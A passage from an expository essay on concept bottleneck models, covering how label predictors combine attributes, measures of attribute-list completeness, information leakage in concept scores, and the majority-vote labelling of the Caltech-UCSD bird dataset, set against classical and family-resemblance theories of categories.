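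Adding a layer to f removes the limit. One unit can detect "A and B" with a cut-off of 1.5, another can detect "C and D", and an output unit can accept any input that activates either one. Koh and colleagues used a three-layer network as f for the knee x-rays. Using a single layer for the birds limited the model less than it might have, because the majority vote had left each species with only one list of attributes, even if the species had several plumages.

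*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) argues against purely linear label predictors with the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is white or brown depending on its environment. The paper treats this as an "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), which no weighted sum with a cut-off can express, because the sum would have to accept each colour alone but reject the two together. But a fox halfway through its moult has both colours and is still an arctic fox, so an ordinary "or" is enough, and a sum of the two colours with a cut-off of 0.5 can express that.

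Their own model puts a layer of logic gates between the attributes and the weighted sum. Each gate takes two attributes and learns which of 16 operations to apply. Every operation has a version for soft scores, so training can adjust the network gradually. "Exclusive or", for instance, becomes a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if one score is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 if both are 1 or both are 0.

With the gates, accuracy on birds rose from 75.2% to 81.1%. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it rose from 55.4% to 68.5%. I would expect some of this gain if many classes depended on combinations of attributes, but for birds there is evidence against that explanation.

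An ordinary multi-layer f can also represent combinations, but it did worse on birds than the linear one (72.6%). Pairing the attributes at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair. One of the learned combinations for the grasshopper sparrow is "grey primary colour or olive belly, but not both". This may help distinguish it from the other 199 species, but it's hard to believe it's part of what makes a bird a grasshopper sparrow.

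### Do people find weighted sums easier?

If people sort things by adding up matching features, as prototype theories assume, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people instead compare a new item with the examples they remember. On this view, close similarity to one remembered member can count for more than moderate similarity to several, and linear separability has no special importance. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, found no evidence in four experiments that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify.

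In the fourth experiment described in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, 2020), participants learned to sort photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and type of smile. Each category had three combinations of features. For one group, a 2-of-3 rule separated the categories. For the other group, each category contained a pair of exact opposites. Two opposites together have every feature exactly once, so their sums add up to the same total in both categories, and no cut-off can separate one pair from the other. Average similarity within and between categories was the same in both versions. The groups made about the same number of errors.

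This was thin evidence, because each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 ever got through the set twice in a row without a mistake. Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, longer training and simple geometric figures, and this time the non-separable categories were easier. Students who learned them were right 81% of the time during training and 92% in the final test, compared with 75% and 84% for students who learned the 2-of-3 rule.

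Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, think that the difficulty of categories with yes-or-no features depends on the length of the shortest rule that defines them using "and", "or" and "not". By their count, the rule for the non-separable categories mentions features 5 times and the rule for the separable ones 8 times. If the rules only have to work for the six figures that students saw in training, the difference shrinks to 4 mentions versus 5. Better support comes from three older category structures with equally long rules. Their error rates were 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5%, and the only linearly separable structure had the 6.5% rate.

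The studies that found non-separable categories harder mostly used features that vary continuously. Rosedahl and Ashby tested whether separability matters with 120 students, using disks whose stripes differed in width and angle. When they matched the categories for difficulty in other respects, separability made no difference. However, *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) reports that separability may matter more when categories have more members and differ more from one another, as many everyday categories do. A linear label predictor can represent family resemblance, but this is weak evidence that it sorts things the way people do.

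### An exact condition for every predicted class

In one sense, any deterministic bottleneck model with hard scores does have necessary and sufficient conditions for its classes. The proof is short:

1. With k attributes, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of zeros and ones.
2. Since f is deterministic and sees only the pattern, it assigns each pattern to exactly one class.
3. Collect all the patterns that f assigns to "crow". Describe each one by stating, for every attribute, whether it is present or absent, and join these statements with "and".
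4. Join the descriptions with "or". The model predicts "crow" if the resulting statement is true, and only if it is true.

Logicians call a statement of this form a disjunctive normal form, or DNF. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that every yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs can be written as one. This holds whether f is a weighted sum, a deep network or a table filled in by hand.

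For the 3-of-6 rule, the statement starts with 42 descriptions and simplifies to 20 terms, one for each choice of three attributes: "A and B and C, or A and B and D", and so on. Every term is needed, because a bird with only the three attributes in that term satisfies no other. Such statements soon become unmanageable as the number of attributes grows. With 112 attributes, "at least half of them" takes about 4 × 10³² terms.

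The result gives little support to the classical theory. It would hold even if f assigned patterns to classes at random, so it can't be evidence about the categories. Wittgenstein also dismissed this move as playing with words. The classical theory says that a category has features that are each necessary, but none of the six features is necessary in the 3-of-6 case. If a classical theorist counts "has at least three of the six" as a feature that every member has, then any category with a boundary has a definition, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

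Still, unlike Wittgenstein's long disjunction, the rule "at least three of the six" does help with new candidates, because it settles every possible pattern of attributes in advance. This means that a model with hard scores always draws a boundary, whereas Wittgenstein thought that we use "game" without having drawn one.

The condition also determines only whether the model predicts "crow". The bird models make mistakes, so a bird can meet the condition without being a crow. And there are about 5 × 10³³ possible patterns of 112 attributes but only 11,788 photographs, so f's output is an extrapolation for nearly all patterns.

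### Label predictors that produce rules

Some researchers design f so that people can read its rules, and they often describe those rules in the language of the classical theory. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) train a model that learns a template of zeros and ones for each class and predicts the class whose template is nearest to the attribute scores. In their example, the template is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the scores are 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The differences add up to a distance of 1.4.

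They say that a template specifies the "necessary" evidence for a class, but they also appeal to prototype theory, which fits the arithmetic better. The difference is 1 minus the score where the template has a 1, and the score itself where it has a 0. Choosing the smallest distance is therefore the same as choosing the highest weighted sum, with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant for each class. No attribute is necessary. If the first score in the example fell from 0.7 to 0, the distance would rise to 2.1, but the class might still be the nearest.

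Zhang and colleagues add a maximum distance, which the ordinary linear layer lacks. They set it using examples held back from training, so that the true class falls within it in, say, 95% of cases. The model can then return every class within that distance. There may be several or none, so the model doesn't have to classify a picture of a teapot as a bird. For hard scores, this is an m-of-n rule. With 112 attributes and a maximum distance of 10, at least 102 attributes must match the template.

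Barbiero and colleagues train f to use few attributes for each class. They measure an attribute's importance by the size of its weights, convert these sizes into shares that add up to 1, and penalise f for spreading the shares widely. After training, they round the scores of the remaining attributes to 0 or 1, list the patterns that occur in the data, and join the ones f accepts into an "if and only if" statement.

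One of their tasks was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using the names of the digits as attributes. The network's rule was that a digit is odd if and only if it is exactly one of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. This rule is correct, but it is a list of the odd digits. The usual definition of "odd", not divisible by two, also applies to 11.

For birds, the network was 93% accurate, and the extracted statements matched its predictions on new data 99.9% of the time. But consistency, a measure of how often the same attributes appeared in the statements from five training runs, was only 36%, compared with 100% for the digits. If each species had one definition in terms of these attributes and the method was finding it, the runs should have produced more similar statements. A more likely explanation is that many of a species' attributes occur together, so several different short lists identify it about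 equally well.

Neural DNF models build "and" and "or" into the network itself. Each unit takes inputs of 1 for present and −1 for absent, computes their weighted sum, and adds a constant

β = δ × (the largest weight − the sum of all the weights),

ignoring minus signs on the weights. Suppose that there are three inputs with weights of 6. If δ is 1, the constant is 6 − 18 = −12. With all three attributes present, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, and with one missing it is 6 − 12 = −6. The unit accepts totals above zero, so it works as an "and". If δ is −1, the constant is 12, a single attribute is enough, and the unit works as an "or". As with the six attributes, the only difference is where the cut-off falls.

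Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo trained such a network on the bird attributes, with an extra layer to ensure that only one species came out true, and then converted it into rules. For three species of albatross, the rules were short and made no mistakes. One rule was that a bird with a white crown is a Laysan albatross, which works among those three species, but many other birds have white crowns. With 200 species, the network was still perfect, but the extracted rules scored only 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1 described above.

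Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, found part of the reason for such losses. Their example is an "and" unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 and a constant of −12, where a negative weight means that the attribute's absence counts in favour. If all five conditions hold, the total is 6. If one of the two heavy conditions fails, the total drops to −6. If one of the three light conditions fails, the total is 2, which is still above zero, but if two of them fail, it is −2. So the unit requires both heavy conditions and at least two of the three light ones. The old conversion method turned it into a rule that required all five conditions, which changed some of its answers.

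They prove that you can always replace a unit like this with several strict "and" units joined by "or", in this case three. They also report that such units are common in trained networks, even when training includes a penalty meant to prevent them. In their experiments, which used tables of data rather than bird photographs, training turned some units that were designed to work like definitions into m-of-n rules.

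Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) use the classical vocabulary most openly, in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. They call the inputs to "and" units "necessary" and the inputs to "or" units "sufficient", and they want a network to discover the definition of a green ball by learning to recognise green balls. A positive weight on an "and" unit is the probability that the input is necessary. Suppose this is 0.9 for "green", and a certain ball has a 0.2 chance of being green. The ball fails the requirement only if green is necessary and the ball isn't green. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the ball has a 0.28 chance of passing. The unit treats its inputs as independent and multiplies their probabilities of passing together.

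Noughts and crosses is a better example than a green ball, because the phrase "green ball" already names both features. The network learned from finished boards to predict whether crosses had won, and it recovered the rules exactly. There are eight ways to get three in a line, so its rule is an "or" of eight "ands", and no single square is necessary. Winning has a simple definition, getting three in a line, but the network's inputs describe only single squares, not lines.

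Perreault and colleagues also give each unit a constant to account for relevant facts missing from the inputs. If the inputs record that an object is a ball but not what colour it is, the constant is an estimate of how likely a ball is to be green. Even a network designed to learn definitions has to allow for attributes missing from its list.

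## Are the listed attributes enough to fix the class?

The label predictor, whatever its form, can't tell apart two species with the same attribute scores. The design therefore depends on completeness (y ⊥ x | c). Completeness is weaker than the second half of a definition, the claim that the features are together sufficient.

A list of attributes is sufficient only if it fixes the class in every possible case, but it is complete if the photograph adds no further information about the class. If two species look exactly alike and are equally common, both the attributes and the photograph leave even odds between them, so the list is complete without being sufficient. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, under which a list is incomplete if the attributes leave any uncertainty about the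 class. The two standards of completeness differ only when the photograph also leaves the class uncertain.

Completeness also depends on the dataset and on what the input records. A mark like the albatross's white crown may identify a species among three but not among 200. Photographs don't show whether a man is married, so a list of visible attributes for "bachelor" could be complete for a set of photographs and still leave out marital status, the feature that matters most.

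If the listed attributes define a class, the list is complete. Correct labels for those attributes determine the class in every dataset, and the photograph adds no further information about it. But a list can also be complete without defining the class. If membership requires any two of three attributes, those three determine the class, but none of them is necessary. A bottleneck model can therefore assume that its list is complete without assuming that its classes have definitions. It does assume that somebody can write down everything relevant in advance, which may be impossible for "game", a concept Wittgenstein thought we leave open to new cases.

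### Two measures of completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early measure. They wanted to find attributes that account for the predictions of an already trained network, so they compared the accuracy that the attributes allow with the accuracy of the network itself:

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_x − a_r)

Here a_c is the best accuracy possible from the attribute scores alone, a_x is the accuracy of the unrestricted network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a_c is 60%, a_x is 82.5%, and a_r is 0.5% on a bird classification task, the score is (60 − 0.5)/(82.5 − 0.5), or about 0.73.

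In one example, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each attribute is present, and the class depends on whether the number of attributes present is odd. The full list has a completeness score of 1. If you remove any one attribute, the rest can't predict the class better than chance, and the score falls to 0. So you can't judge completeness one attribute at a time, and a list with 111 of 112 relevant attributes can still be far from complete.

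In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) object that a score based on accuracy can miss information. In an invented example, half of all patients have a certain shadow on their x-ray, and 90% of them have a disease, compared with 60% of the other patients. If the attribute list leaves out the shadow and contains nothing else of use, the best guess is "disease" for everyone, which is right 75% of the time. Seeing the x-rays doesn't improve accuracy, because "disease" is the best guess with or without the shadow. Yeh and colleagues' score is therefore 1, although the list doesn't help predict who has the disease.

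Havasi and colleagues measure information instead:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The mutual information I(y; c) measures how much knowing the attributes reduces uncertainty about the class. In the x-ray example it is zero, so C is zero too. C equals 1 exactly when the class is independent of the input given the attributes (y ⊥ x | c).

### How class information leaks into the scores

An incomplete attribute list should limit a model's accuracy. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) set up a task where the limit is easy to work out. They drew three independent random numbers and defined the class by whether at least two were positive. Then they left the third number off the attribute list. If the two listed numbers have the same sign, they determine the class. In the other half of cases, the class depends entirely on the missing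 number.

A network trained on the correct values of the two attributes reached an AUC of 0.875. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The highest AUC possible with these two attributes is 0.875, because in a quarter of the pairs of one positive and one negative case, both cases depend on the missing number and the model has to guess.

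A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two attributes reached 0.999. Since the missing attribute was independent of the listed ones, the exact values of their scores must have carried information about it. Each score predicted the missing attribute with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that reflected only its own attribute would have had an AUC of 0.5.

Havasi and colleagues explain this kind of leakage with cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so correct yes-or-no labels for these attributes can't separate them. But suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for a tail, and gives dogs the reverse (the numbers are invented). All four scores correctly indicate that the attribute is present, yet the label predictor can identify the animal by checking which score is higher.

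Joint training encourages this code. Under the usual loss, lowering the score of an attribute that is present from 0.95 to 0.90 adds about 0.05 to the loss, or 0.0005 if attribute errors have a weight of 0.01, as in Koh and colleagues' bird models. A label predictor that can't distinguish cats from dogs has a loss of 0.69 on every animal, and the code removes nearly all of it. The code also makes correct interventions harmful. If someone confirms that a dog has fur and sets that score to 1, fur scores higher than tail, and the model predicts "cat".

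In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage in the knee x-ray task, where the model predicts a grade of arthritis from ten attributes. They trained models with only one attribute in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor given that attribute's true value. The table shows the root mean square error in the predicted grade, with the range over the ten attributes in the middle column.

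| What the label predictor receives | One attribute | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True attribute values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single score did almost as well as all ten, so it very likely expressed more than one attribute. The low error of 0.16 suggests that the ten attributes are close to complete for this task. With ten predicted scores, most of the remaining error seems to come from reading the attributes off the x-ray.

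Margeloiu and colleagues blamed leakage on joint training, because a concept predictor trained on its own isn't rewarded for encoding the class. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage can happen without that reward. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor on two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the predictor's two scores. The correct labels were "no" for every image, so they were useless for this task and the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

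The reason is that a soft score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, even when none is a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that both scores correlated with the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that this direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless attributes, defined by random cuts through the space of possible images, also leaked information, and that the leakage grew with the number of attributes. Even hard (yes-or-no) scores for these attributes carried more information about the images than one might expect, perhaps because k such scores can divide images into as many as 2ᵏ groups. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a list of attributes describes the class. They point out that a model's tremor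 score may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors have little to do with the disease in that dataset.

### Attempts to stop the leak

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to recover its attribute but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole photograph. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else the photograph shows. They also add random noise to the scores during training, which makes it harder for small differences between them to carry other information.

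Other researchers have worked on measuring leakage, including Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2026). One test is whether a score ĉᵢ carries more information about the class than the correct attribute label cᵢ does (I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)). In the digit experiment, the labels were always "no" and so carried no information, which means that all the information the scores carried about odd and even was leakage. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), hard scores leak too, though less, and real problems often violate y ⊥ x | c.

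Havasi and colleagues keep hard scores and try to recover the accuracy that these models usually lose. They lose it partly because an ordinary concept predictor treats the attributes as independent given the photograph. If an animal has either fur or scales and the photograph makes both equally likely, this predictor gives a 25% chance that the animal has both and a 25% chance that it has neither. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model predicts the attributes in order and uses earlier predictions as inputs for later ones, so after predicting fur it can rule out scales.

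The other cause of leakage is an incomplete list of attributes. Havasi and colleagues address this by adding a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no attributes that the model learns for itself. A user who wants the named attributes alone to explain a prediction can leave out the side channel, and the model then averages over the likely values of the unnamed attributes. They report that their hard models are about as accurate as leaky soft ones, predict attributes much better and respond much better to interventions.

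A side channel keeps the missing information separate from the named attributes, but adding one means accepting that the named attributes aren't sufficient. The unnamed attributes may not match anything people would recognise. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed soft score to their 2-of-3 task, the score didn't reliably capture the missing attribute and sometimes carried information about the listed ones instead.

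### Attribute vectors

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, respond to incomplete lists by replacing each attribute's single score with a vector, a list of numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tests a version with 16 numbers per attribute. The network computes two vectors for each attribute from the photograph, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the probability p that the attribute is present:

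p × (presence vector) + (1 − p) × (absence vector)

If a birder says that the wing is black, p becomes 1, and the label predictor receives only the presence vector for that attribute. The network computed that vector from this particular photograph, so even after the correction it can still carry information about the beak or the background that the attribute list leaves out. During training, a program also corrects each attribute with 25% probability, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

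The drawback is that "black wing" no longer stands for the same thing in every photograph. Two species with black wings can have different "black wing" vectors, and the label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart. This is somewhat like a circular definition, such as defining a bachelor as a man who is unmarried in the way that bachelors are. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the richer vectors tend to leak more information than single scores, and may make these models harder to interpret than ordinary bottleneck models.

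### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Attribute labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every attribute that a task will need, so real lists are usually incomplete. A model that uses only such a list will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. On this view, it is better to let the missing information through in a controlled way.

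Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part of the model's representation contains whatever the attributes miss about the class, and the information about each named attribute is in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, training includes an extra loss that measures the error in predicting the class after a program has corrected every attribute.

In the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 scores and 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3%, and it recognised the named attributes about as well (AUC 0.937 compared with 0.939). On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species. Two non-leaky models with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without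 the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

The overlap is good evidence that the two models use the named attributes in similar ways, but weaker evidence that those attributes explain the leaky model's predictions, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the non-leaky model was with every attribute corrected, so it was probably using information that the list doesn't contain.

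Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a non-leaky model can only partially explain its predictions if the list is incomplete. I don't think this is right for a strict bottleneck, where the prediction depends only on the attribute scores. Those scores fully explain the prediction, even when it is wrong, though they only partially explain why the bird belongs to its species. Someone checking a model for errors may care more about the prediction, and for that purpose the less accurate model has an advantage.

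It is also disputed whether people can still correct a leaky model. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, some leaky models responded well to corrections and others hardly at all, but training with the extra loss made most of the unresponsive ones respond. It even worked on an ordinary network that had never been trained to predict attribute labels. Afterwards, 22 of the network's units predicted the attributes they stood in for with an average AUC of 0.81. However, Espinosa Zarlenga et al. (2025) had found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that leaked information can stop corrections from helping properly when the inputs differ from the training data.

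Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. For example, suppose that the class depends only on whether a bird's wing is black, that the black-wing score is sometimes wrong, and that an unnamed score flags the errors. The label predictor can get every bird right by reversing the black-wing score whenever an error is flagged. But if a person corrects a wrong score, the flag remains, so the label predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the class wrong.

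They also tested models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, correcting the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than before any corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that make things worse reduced this to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy (from 78.2% to 78.1%). The damage was usually small, but it was more common when the list was less complete. Since a birder is unlikely to check 50 attributes, the results after only some corrections matter more in practice than the result after all 50.

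### Do longer lists help?

The obvious remedy for incomplete lists is to make them longer, and language models have made this easy. A program can prompt a language model for the typical features of each class, and a model trained on images and text can then score how well each photograph matches each listed feature.

Tapli and colleagues used lists of attributes that GPT-3 wrote from the class names. Purely linear models can bypass the attributes, so they added a non-linear step to the concept predictor. On photographs from 100 classes, their model was 85.5% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a classifier that used the image representation directly. When they replaced the attributes with random strings, accuracy fell by about 25 points. The content of the list therefore matters in this design, but even with random strings the model did far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

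They also suggest a way to check a list before training. For each photograph, they take the 100 attributes that match best, scale the match scores to add up to 1, and compute their entropy. Entropy is low when a few attributes dominate, and here it can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.61. The GPT-3 list scored 3.66 and a list of terms from Roman law scored 4.50. The gap was much smaller for birds, where the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman law terms scored 4.49. This measures whether a list picks out something specific in each photograph, but a list can do that and still omit the one mark that separates two species.

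A longer list also has a cost, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, work out for a simplified linear model. Let d be the number of dimensions in the image representation, n the number of training examples and k the number of attributes. R_b is the expected error without a bottleneck, and ε measures how much of the correct rule the attributes can't express. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the expected error with the bottleneck is

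R_c = [1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] × R_b + n[1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε

Suppose d is 512, n is 100 and the list misses nothing, so ε is zero. With 50 attributes, the error is 82% of what it would be without a bottleneck, and with 200 attributes it is 88%. Extra attributes that add nothing make the model worse because it has more to learn from the same examples. But if the list does miss something, the penalty grows with the amount of data, as the coefficient of ε rises from about 0.04 with 10 examples to 0.35 with 100.

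Their experiments fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lists of fewer than 100 attributes did better with few training examples, and lists of more than 200 did better with many. GPT-4 proposed the attributes, and a program kept those that both varied enough between images and reduced the estimated error.

In *Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a bottleneck model to recognise four basic-level categories (everyday categories at the level of "chair" or "car") from features shared by their narrower subclasses, twelve in all. They report high accuracy, which fits Rosch and Mervis's finding that members of such categories have many attributes in common. But telling four categories apart is much easier than telling each of them from everything else, so shared features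 could be enough for this task without being sufficient for membership. Also, according to Tapli and colleagues, this type of model can be accurate with irrelevant attributes, though Xie and colleagues did run further tests of whether theirs had learned more than a mapping from images to labels.

### Predicting a class and saying what it is

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's results also show why the best list for prediction can differ from a definition. Their best list depends on how many photographs are available, whereas a triangle has three sides however many triangles you have seen. Their program also discards attributes that hardly vary between images. If every photograph shows a cat or a dog, the program would drop "is an animal" because it doesn't help tell them apart, even though being an animal is one of the few plausible necessary conditions for being a dog.

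A list chosen for prediction can also include attributes that don't belong in a definition. In another experiment by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, most of the dogs in the training photographs were outdoors and most of the cats were indoors. "Outdoors" would have been very useful for telling them apart in those photographs, and adding it could have raised either measure of completeness. The researchers checked by hand that the list contained nothing about the surroundings. When they tested the model on a different mix of photographs, it did better than a classifier that used the whole image representation, and its advantage was greatest when the training photographs were most unbalanced. The training photographs alone gave them little reason to exclude "outdoors", so they had to rely on already knowing that dogs can be indoors.

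## One attribute list for every bird of a species

Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same list of 112 attribute labels, although birds of one species vary and the people who labelled the photographs made mistakes. Anyone who has a bird's labels can therefore, in principle, work out its species without seeing the photograph. In effect, Koh and colleagues wrote a definition for each species, whether or not the species has one.

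### From photographs to one list per species

The photographs come from a public dataset, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took the names of 200 species from an online field guide and collected 11,788 photographs from Flickr. Most species have 60 photographs. The 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and are divided into 28 groups. Belly colour, for example, is a group of 15 attributes, one for each colour.

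Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled the photographs. Five workers marked the position of the beak, wings and other parts in each photograph, but only one judged the bird's attributes. These workers weren't bird experts, and some options are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers might call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown.

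To deal with this, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes. If workers had marked an attribute as present in more than 50% of a species' photographs, all of that species' photographs got the attribute, and otherwise none did. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

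The second step makes sense for training, since a network can't learn much from an attribute with very few positive examples. But it also removes any attribute that only one species has. Such an attribute would have been sufficient to identify that species in the dataset, so it is the sort of mark a classical theorist would have looked for first.

### 31 votes against 29

Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and workers marked "black wing" as present in 31 of them and absent in 29. The majority vote labels all 60 photographs "black wing", overwriting 29 answers. If a worker had marked the attribute absent in just one of those 31, the count would have been 30 to 30, which isn't more than half, and none of the 60 would have the label.

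Now suppose that the workers made no mistakes. The species has black-winged males and brown-winged females, and 36 of the photographs show males while 24 show females. The vote marks "black wing" as present and "brown wing" as absent for the whole species, so each photograph of a female has two false labels. These photographs stay in the training data, so training pushes the concept predictor to output "black wing" for brown wings.

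If 24 birds of a species have black wings, 20 have brown and 16 have grey, no colour has a majority, so the species' attribute list includes no wing colour.

The vote can also produce a list that fits no bird. Suppose a species is a polythetic class, held together by family resemblance, with 15 birds of each of the types ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Each feature occurs in 45 of the 60 birds, so all four win their votes. The species is then defined by the list ABCD, although no bird has all four features.

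Koh and colleagues chose the hard cut-off themselves. According to the documentation in GitHub's *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, the dataset also includes a table of how often, in percentages, people judge each attribute to be present in each species. These percentages would distinguish a species with 31 black-winged birds from one with 60, but every bird of a species would still have the same numbers.

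### The case for voting

Voting is a good way to remove random errors. Suppose that every bird of a species has black wings and that each worker has a 70% chance of seeing this correctly. If the workers' mistakes are independent, the chance that 60 of them fail to produce a majority for "black wing" is less than one in a thousand.

The vote also makes the task easier. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared bird models with and without the vote and found that it can greatly improve accuracy. They also generated artificial data and controlled how much the members of a class differed in their attributes. Models made more errors in predicting the class when the members varied more, even after a program had corrected the attributes.

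A vote can't remove workers' mistakes without also removing real variation between birds. Mistakes could produce 42 votes for "black wing" and 18 against, but you would expect the same totals if the workers were always right and 30% of the birds had brown wings. Koh and colleagues justify the method by saying that birds of the same species mostly share their attributes in this dataset, except for hidden body parts and differences between sexes and ages.

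Asking several workers about each photograph would have helped to separate disagreement between workers from differences between birds, since they would all have been looking at the same bird. The dataset has five answers per photograph about where the beak is, but only one about its shape.

### Two hundred different lists

The voted lists work as definitions only if no two species have the same one. Shin and colleagues' results imply that the lists are all different. When a program replaced every predicted attribute with the voted label, the species error fell to 0%. The label predictor couldn't have distinguished two species with the same list. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo's network identified all 200 species perfectly from their attributes, which supports the same conclusion. This is unsurprising, since eight yes-or-no attributes are enough to form 256 different lists.

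Within the labelled data, each species therefore has a definition in the full classical sense:

1. Every photograph labelled as a crow has every entry on the crow's list, so each entry is necessary.
2. No photograph of another species has the same list, so the entries are together sufficient.

Many of the entries mark a feature as absent, such as not having a red belly. As with the albatross's white crown, a list is enough to identify a species only among those in the dataset.

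A label predictor trained on these lists doesn't have to treat them as definitions. If it did, one wrong attribute would always rule out the correct species. Shin and colleagues found that a single mistake among the 112 attributes raised the species error by 25%, a large increase, but the model still found the right species in most cases. Each list serves as a definition in the training labels, but a weighted sum learned from those labels can still give the right species when an attribute is wrong.

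### Species without defining traits

Biologists have good reasons to avoid defining a species by its appearance. The male mallard has a green head and the female is a mottled brown, and Linnaeus, who founded modern biological naming, first described them as two species. If all members of a species had to share a plumage, they would still count as two. For such species, field guides show males, females and young birds separately.

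The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr contrasted typological thinking, which treats the type as real and individuals as imperfect copies of it, with population thinking. Population thinking treats the differences between individuals as real and the type as an abstraction, like the average family with 1.8 children. A majority vote over attributes is clearly typological, because it gives every bird of a species the same attributes and discards the differences between them as noise.

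Mayr defined a species in general as a group of populations that interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from other groups. This definition doesn't list the traits of any particular species. It explains why male and female mallards belong to the same species even though they look different.

The philosopher David Hull argued in 1965 that defining species by necessary and sufficient traits is incompatible with evolution. Members of a species have to differ for natural selection to work, and a trait they all share today may disappear from their descendants without any break in the lineage. In the 1970s he went further and argued that a species is a single individual spread out over space and time, with organisms as its parts, rather than a class with conditions for membership. On this view, a crow belongs to its species because of how it is connected to the rest of the species,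 roughly as a branch belongs to a tree, and not because of what it looks like.

A voted list describes what is usual for the species, while a label in the training data applies to one photograph. Using the usual value as the label turns "crows usually have black wings" into "this bird has black wings", which may be false. One could still defend the voted lists as a guide to identification, because a birder who learns that crows have black wings can identify most crows without believing that a white one is impossible.

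### Fifty animals and 85 attributes

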